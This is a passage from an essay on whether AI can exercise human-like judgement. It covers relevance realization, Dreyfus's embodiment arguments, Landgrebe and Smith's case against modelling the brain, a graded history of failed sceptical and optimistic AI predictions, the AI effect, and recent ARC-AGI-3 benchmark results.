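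Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms escape this because they have goals of their own. A living cell must keep making and repairing its own parts. Its enzymes drive the reactions that produce more enzymes, and if the process stops, the cell dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, even if it is a bacterium. A machine has only the purposes people give it, and nothing is good or bad for the machine itself.

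### Open-ended prompts

The regress threatens a system that must choose every frame by deliberate search. People don't choose every frame this way. The official's nerve cells respond to some features of a situation before she has chosen anything, and LLMs have something comparable. As an LLM produces each word, it calculates how much weight to give each earlier piece of the text, using settings that training has adjusted to improve its predictions. No programmer specified that lifts matter in floods. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the training goal is itself a frame. It is, but predicting what people write is a goal broad enough to cover floods, lifts and almost anything else.

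The official has to find what matters to the residents, not what is good for herself, and her own survival isn't at risk. Her job gives her this purpose, and a machine could be useful with the same kind of purpose.

Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can mimic the process, and claim only that no algorithm will capture all of it. Their comparison with Gödel's theorem is only an analogy. They object to the claim that thought is computation, which they distinguish from simulating thought approximately. The argument from the brain needs only a close enough simulation. People don't grasp everything relevant either, so for decisions the important question is how much a machine misses compared with a capable person.

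Current LLMs miss few of the relevant facts in short cases. In Zhu and Lazar's study, Claude Opus 4.6 listed most of the points that philosophers had found in moral dilemmas, without being told what to look for. This is strong evidence that an algorithm can pick out relevant facts without a programmer's list. But the dilemmas already left out most of the irrelevant detail.

Results are worse when a system has to notice a fact that nobody has mentioned. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, many models failed to notice that a question lacked a necessary fact. Anthropic's shop agents didn't recognize that an unusual onion contract might be illegal. A fairer test would hide a mention of the basement lift motor in 500 pages of the home's maintenance records, ask for an evacuation plan, and compare how often LLMs and experienced managers mention the motor.

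Some researchers now use the theory of relevance realization as a source of engineering ideas. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the theory into computational principles for organising large amounts of information so that a system can reason about it. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that Vervaeke's earlier account was also computational. In that account, an organism balances competing strategies, such as exploring and exploiting.

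If Jaeger and colleagues are right, no computer can realise relevance in the full sense they mean, though that wouldn't prevent one from making good decisions. They define machines as physical devices that run algorithms, so their argument doesn't cover an artificial organism that built and repaired itself.

### Skill and the body

Hubert Dreyfus had explained relevance in terms of the body decades earlier. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that people see things as already meaningful, rather than starting with neutral facts and working out what they mean. A chair looks like something to sit on because people have knees and get tired. A programmer who describes the chair as a list of facts has to add rules for when each fact matters, then rules for when to apply those rules.

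Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later described how people become skilled. A learner driver follows a rule, such as changing gear at a set speed. With practice she responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and eventually changes gear without thinking about it. An experienced night nurse may likewise see that a resident is ill before she can say what looks wrong. Dreyfus thought that such experts no longer apply rules at all, even unconsciously, so a programmer who asked them for their rules would get only the ones they had used as beginners.

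Neural networks avoid that difficulty, because they learn from examples. LLMs also have indirect access to bodily life, because people with bodies wrote the text they learn from. For example, an LLM has never been tired, but it has learned from a vast number of descriptions of tired people.

Critics of Dreyfus, including the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, argued that books can teach much of what people normally learn through their bodies. Their evidence was Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. She had little use of her hands and had learned about the world largely from books that others read to her, yet she was highly intelligent and well informed. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body that felt things and moved through the world, and that this let her understand other people's lives. He was right that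 she is a poor model for a system with no body, but her case suggests that a person can acquire good judgement with far less bodily skill than most people have.

Some knowledge may never be written down. A carer lifting a frail woman from a chair feels the woman's weight shift and adjusts her own grip without being able to describe how. A system that learned only from text would probably lift people badly. But to decide whether to evacuate, it might need only the carer's report that the woman can't be moved without a hoist.

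Dreyfus's argument from the body, like his objection to symbols and rules, counts mainly against programs that apply stated rules. It may also count against any system without a body, at least for physical skills. It doesn't rule out a robot that learns by acting. In a 2007 article, Dreyfus wrote that success would require a model of the particular way people are embodied, including their needs and pleasures. He thought there was little hope of building one, which is a claim about feasibility.

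### Modelling the brain

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that engineers could build a machine with human-level general intelligence only if they had a mathematical model that predicted accurately enough how such intelligence works. Such models exist for the solar system and for jet engines, whose parts and forces stay much the same.

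Landgrebe and Smith argue that the brain is a different kind of system. It constantly takes in energy, its connections change as it works, and the same signal can have different effects depending on the context and what happened before. It also never settles into a stable statistical pattern, so even a very long record of its past behaviour isn't representative of what it will do next. They use this last point against both machine learning and explicit models of the brain.

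According to *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025), neuroscientists have tried for nearly two centuries to match behaviour to measurements of the brain, and still have few robust results. The article argues that complexity may make some of this matching impossible. That would make it harder for engineers to find the brain's method of judging and write it into a program. It would matter less to engineers who copied the brain cell by cell, because they would need good models of cells and their connections but wouldn't need to know which activity produces which decision. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a single cell is also too complex to model adequately, but nobody knows how much of that detail affects decisions.

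Models of complex systems can still be useful. The atmosphere is complex, but forecasters can predict tomorrow's rain, and a climate simulation can produce realistic storms without predicting any real one. Similarly, a simulated official would only need to decide as well as the real one, as Turing's comparison with the differential analyser showed. Changing patterns are a problem for systems that learn from old data, but also for people, who learn from past experience.

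The main reply is that a machine need not copy the brain to match its decisions. Aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and a calculator does arithmetic without a model of a mathematician. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* favours drawing on human psychology, but still calls AI that takes no inspiration from the brain "perfectly reasonable". No one had to model a forecaster's brain to build the AI systems that now rival strong human forecasters.

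Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can beat people at narrow tasks, and they could count forecasting as one. It is harder to call an LLM narrow, since the same model can discuss a flood, an insurance policy and a patient's symptoms. But the failures of AI agents working over days and weeks show that this breadth doesn't yet amount to human-level general ability.

They intend their argument to rule out human-level general intelligence in any computer that people could build, whatever its design. It does so only if builders need a predictive model of the intelligence they are trying to produce. That premise is doubtful, because farmers bred skilled sheepdogs for centuries without a model of a dog's brain, and developers trained LLMs without a theory that predicted what the models would be able to do. The lack of such a theory still matters, because a developer who can't predict how a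 system will behave in untested situations can't assure the official that it will decide well when the river rises higher than ever before.

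## The record of predictions that machines would never do something

Landgrebe and Smith put the word "never" in the title of their book. People who reject such claims often list earlier ones that failed and conclude that the new one will fail too. The strength of that argument depends on what the earlier sceptics claimed. Some meant that no machine would ever do a task, while others meant only that no machine would do it soon, or that one way of building machines would never achieve it.

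### What the sceptics wrote

Hubert Dreyfus's views on chess are the usual example, and writers often report them loosely. According to *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com, he asserted in 1965 that no program could beat even a ten-year-old. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, his 1992 book said that strong chess computers would always be science fiction. That claim doesn't belong in a fair count of such predictions, because the article paraphrases the book and gives no page number.

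Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program in 1960, and added that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Both statements described the programs of the time, but he also made a forecast. He thought digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal games such as draughts, but could make only a little progress in complex formal games such as chess, and none in activities without fixed rules, such as translation. He argued that significant developments in those last two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. His forecast therefore applied to every digital computer, but not to all possible machines.

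In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt. Dreyfus lost badly. He later called himself a rank amateur, according to *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017). Mac Hack was the first program to play in human tournaments and earn a rating, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Mac Hack*. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with Dreyfus's line about amateur chess as the only comment. He protested that the line was a statement of fact, not a prediction.

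He was right about that sentence, but Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, showed why this didn't save the forecast. If Mac Hack was a significant development, the forecast had already failed. If it wasn't, because it couldn't beat the world champion, then the limit that Dreyfus had called "near" was beyond the ability of most human players. Dreyfus then had no grounds for saying that expecting machines with ordinary human abilities was close to self-delusion.

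The next table sets his forecast beside five other claims.

| Who and when | Claim | Meaning | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| René Descartes, 1637 | No machine could have enough separate devices to act in all of life's situations as reason lets people act | Never, for practical purposes | No machine does this yet |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translation, and more than slight progress in chess, need a different sort of computer | Not by this method | Digital computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and now translate well |
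| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979 | No program that only plays chess will beat everyone | Not by this method | A program that only played chess beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Garry Kasparov, 1988 | No computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Not soon | A computer beat one ten months later |
| Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, 2004 | It is hard to imagine finding the rules for a left turn across traffic | Not by this method | Driverless taxis that rely heavily on machine learning carry passengers |
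| Nate Silver, 2025 | AI will need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters | Not soon | AI probably matched them on one benchmark by July 2026, though this is disputed |

Only Descartes came close to saying that machines would never do something, namely act as well as a person in every situation that people face. No machine yet does this, so his claim still stands. His reason was that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for every kind of action, but Turing removed that reason by pointing out that one computer can imitate many machines.

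In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might refuse a game because it would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, later beat the world champion, Kasparov. Davis already considered the prediction thoroughly disproved in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after an earlier match that Kasparov won in 1996.

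Davis also thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point about stepping back from the game. Kasparov did this in 1996, and won by working out where Deep Blue was weak. Deep Blue couldn't step back, and couldn't even answer whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. Stepping back in this way is a form of metacognition, which Johnson and colleagues place at the centre of wisdom. Kasparov still lost in 1997, so a machine without this ability can beat a person who has it, at least at chess.

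Kasparov had twice underestimated computers. Scientific American (1990) reports that when a journalist asked him in January 1988 whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way" and offered his advice to any grandmaster who had difficulties. In November 1988 the grandmaster Bent Larsen lost to Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue. In the first game of Kasparov's 1996 match against Deep Blue, the computer offered a pawn with no forced way of winning it back. Kasparov recalled in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* that he had thought a computer would never make such a move. Knowing more about chess than almost anyone gave him little insight into what a computer could do.

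In *The New Division of Labor*, the economists Levy and Murnane described everything a driver sees and hears while turning left across oncoming traffic, and found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce the driver's behaviour. This was a reasonable view in 2004. In March of that year, the best entry in a US military race for driverless vehicles covered less than 8 miles of a desert course of about 140. Five vehicles finished the 2005 race, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

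Waymo's cars learn much of what they do from data, so Levy and Murnane may have been right that nobody could write down all the rules. But that doesn't mean computers can't drive. Readers could easily conclude that it does, because publicists at one author's university summarized their work in MIT News under the headline *Computers won't replace human capacity for problem-solving in workplace, authors write*, which leaves out the point about rules.

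Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, gave his estimate on a podcast. The economist Tyler Cowen disagreed, expecting AI to need only one or two years. The Forecasting Research Institute mentioned their disagreement in its October 2025 post on ForecastBench, and projected from the trend that LLMs would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. If the parity the institute announced in July 2026 holds up, even Silver's lower figure was about nine years too high. His estimate could still prove right if "matching top forecasters" means beating a full team that discusses and updates its forecasts, or predicting events years ahead as well as people do.

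### What the optimists wrote

Many predictions that machines would soon do something also failed. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, the linguist who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machine translation in important fields might well be a reality in "five, perhaps three" years. Five US government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation research over the next decade, according to Dreyfus.

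In 1966 an official committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would do so soon. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already explained why researchers were confident early on. They had solved many problems quickly and only a few seemed to remain, but they had solved the easiest ones and the rest were very hard.

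Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many early forecasts to their original sources. Most of the forecasts in the next table come from his collection.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leon Dostert, 1954 | Useful machine translation in three to five years | It took decades |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion after 40 years |
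| Herbert Gelernter, 1960 | Machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years | They did not |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines will be able to do any human work within twenty years | They could not, and still cannot |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines will take over the hardest scientific problems in about 1978 | They did not |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | People will have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI within a generation | They had not |

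Simon, a founder of AI research, made his 1960 forecast in an essay that writers often date to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those requiring face-to-face service. This argument is weak, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better. If a machine does accounts ten times as fast as a person and care work twice as fast, it may still make economic sense to use the machine for accounts and employ people as carers. Simon could therefore expect people to keep some jobs and still believe, as he wrote, that machines would be *able* to do them all.

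Other famous forecasts are poorly sourced. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article contained other serious errors. It claimed that a robot called Shakey could explore the moon by itself for months, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor, and the article gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

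A survey represents opinion more fairly than famous quotations do, because it includes people who aren't quoted. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would be as intelligent as an adult human. About 27% expected this within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so about three in five were too optimistic. The others were right that it would take more than 50 years, but nobody can fully assess their forecasts yet.

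Some optimistic predictions about machines came true, but later than forecast. Simon also predicted in 1957 that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 60 years.

### How later researchers graded the forecasts

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases. One was the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name. The organisers, including Minsky, John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, planned for ten people to spend two months working on language, abstraction and self-improving machines. Armstrong and colleagues judged the proposal very wrong, but thought it would have looked like the most reliable forecast available. The organisers had practical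 experience, divided the problem sensibly and knew that a computer couldn't search every possibility. But they wrongly assumed that because they could capture part of a concept such as "abstraction" in a formal model, they could capture the rest.

That grade seems harsh. The organisers wrote that they expected "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems, not that they would solve them in a summer. They also conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They set no date for this, and nobody has settled whether it is true. LLMs now use language well, but their developers never had to describe precisely how people use it.

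Armstrong and colleagues gave Dreyfus a much better grade, though he had no background in AI. They credit him with noticing that AI research kept producing early successes, then great claims, then unexpected difficulties. He also saw that the programs of his day would struggle with ambiguity and context. They think his main fault was pushing his conclusions too far.

They generously credit him with seeing that decent chess computers were a long way off, although one beat him less than two years after his report. They also misquote him as claiming that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", when he wrote more confidently that current difficulties suggested it "is near".

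Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he found it largely correct and impressive in hindsight. In his reading, Dreyfus used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the 1960s, which applied explicit rules to symbols. This reading has some support, because Dreyfus quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and in which no single component had a simple function. Neural networks fit that description well. Dreyfus was right that the methods had to change, but he was wrong to conclude that machines with the necessary abilities would have to be "non-digital", since neural networks run on digital chips.

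Muehlhauser also questions the common story that experts have repeatedly promised human-level AI. He found that their optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that after that, few expected human-level AI soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Even in the early years some were doubtful, including Shannon, who wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

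Both studies suggest that credentials are a poor guide to who will be right. Armstrong and colleagues found no visible difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and no sign that the dates were converging. But Muehlhauser warns against reading much into such collections of predictions. In one widely used set, 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the first AI researchers, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

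### From past failures to future ones

Lists of failed predictions about what machines would never do can exaggerate how often such predictions fail. Suppose people have made 40 of these predictions, and machines have since done 10 of the things they were never supposed to do. Writers remember the 10 failures because they make good stories, along with 2 famous predictions that still stand. Counting only the remembered predictions gives a failure rate of 10 out of 12, or 83%, but the real rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

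Those numbers are invented, and nobody has a complete list of predictions from which to calculate the real ones. People also forget some failed predictions. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers cannot have it. His claim looks wrong, at least if the test is useful translation, but people rarely mention it alongside Dreyfus's.

If a prediction that machines will never do something has no deadline, events can only prove it wrong. In the invented example, the other 30 claims are still open, so the share of failures can rise above 25% but can't fall below it. Counting only the settled claims would give a failure rate of 100%, even if most of the open ones were correct.

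Unlike claims that machines will never do something, claims that they will "eventually" do it can be proven right but not wrong. In a discussion published after a 1961 conference, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" McCarthy's 1977 estimate that AI would take "five to 500 years" had an end date, but no one who heard it would live until then.

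A fair test of such a prediction needs a date and an agreed measure. For example, someone could claim that before 2036 no AI system will run a care home for a year as well as an experienced manager, as judged by inspectors who don't know which is which. A system could prove this wrong at any time before then, and if none did, the claim would be right. Kasparov's answer about grandmasters was easy to check because the question included a date.

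The failed predictions are also less independent than they look. Three of the six sceptical claims in the table are about chess, and the same machine disproved two of them. Better search programs and faster computers explain much of what happened in all three cases. Papert criticised Dreyfus for drawing conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704.

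Even a long record of failed predictions wouldn't by itself show that the next one is likely to fail. If sceptics say "never" about 60% of the tasks that machines will one day do, and about 60% of the tasks that machines never will, their opinion gives no information about which tasks machines will do. It would be a reason to expect success only if they said "never" more often about the tasks that machines later did than about the others. The record is a good reason not to accept Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion on trust, but it isn't an answer to their argument.

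The optimists' record should lower confidence in their forecasts too. Sutskever has suggested that AI may do everything people can in three to ten years, and Hassabis has forecast human-level AI in two or three. Experts made similar forecasts in the 1960s and were wrong. Today's forecasters may be more accurate because they have far more capable systems to extrapolate from, but the early researchers also extrapolated from real successes.

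Machines have tended to master tasks whose results can be checked. A chess program wins or loses, a driverless car reaches its destination or has to stop, and researchers can compare a translation with one by a professional. Developers can use results like these to improve a system over millions of attempts. Forecasting, where AI has recently made progress, offers the same kind of feedback. The decision about the woman who wants to stay in her room doesn't, because no later event will show how much her wish should have counted. The failed predictions are therefore better evidence that AI will estimate floods well than that it will weigh values well.

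Some of these predictions also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. Dreyfus argued that a machine betting on horses would sometimes ignore a decisive fact, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and do worse than an intelligent person. Papert replied that any person will sometimes do worse than some other person. Anyone who claims that machines will never judge well has to specify whose judgement they must match, and how often.

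### The AI effect

Supporters of AI often complain that critics stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, a pattern called the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter popularized a version of the remark in the book where he speculated about chess.

After Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that a program can play chess without deep thinking. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* made the same point about calculators, which show only that arithmetic can be done without a mind.

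Such a change of view can be reasonable. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a new machine has good general judgement. She believes a machine with good judgement would beat the world chess champion 90% of the time, and one without it 5% of the time. If the machine wins, she should raise her estimate to (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 67%. She then learns that a machine can win by searching millions of positions a second, so one without judgement would also win 90% of the time. Winning at chess therefore doesn't distinguish machines with good judgement from those without it, and her estimate should return to 10%.

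Early AI researchers, like the critics, had trusted chess as a test. According to a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that somebody might have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play chess badly. If chess skill is weak evidence of judgement in people, it was probably always weak evidence in machines too.

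But the complaint is fair when critics choose a new test only after a machine passes the old one, and accept no result. They could avoid this by stating in advance what a machine would have to do and why doing it would require judgement. If a machine then succeeded, they would have to show how it had managed without judgement, as chess programs did, or accept that they were wrong. Hofstadter at least admitted publicly that he had been wrong about chess.

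### How quickly a test can fall

Chollet's puzzles avoid one weakness of chess as a test. They are unfamiliar, so long practice at one narrow task should help less. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. People can solve all the games.

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*, as revised in April 2026, reports that the best score by any leading model at launch was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the benchmark on 24 July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A prediction, based on the launch score, that such models would need many years to make progress would have been wrong within six months.

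The foundation obtained these results with its standard "harness", the software that presents each game to a model and passes back its moves. Because this harness isn't tailored to any one company's models, the foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other systems. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model retains during a long game. The 37-point difference came from the harness. The lower score is better evidence of what the model can do in an unfamiliar setting, though the higher one may be more relevant to a user who only wants the games solved.

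OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence as broad as a person's. Chollet had already written in December 2024, when an earlier OpenAI model did well on the first version of the puzzles, that passing them was not the same as reaching AGI. He proposed that a sign of AGI would be that people could no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

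The games test whether a player can work out what is going on when nobody has explained it, which the official also has to do. Astra's score is therefore better evidence about judgement than Deep Blue's victory was. But every game has a goal that its designer chose, and a program can check whether the player has reached it. The official has to decide what to aim for, and she may never learn whether she chose well.
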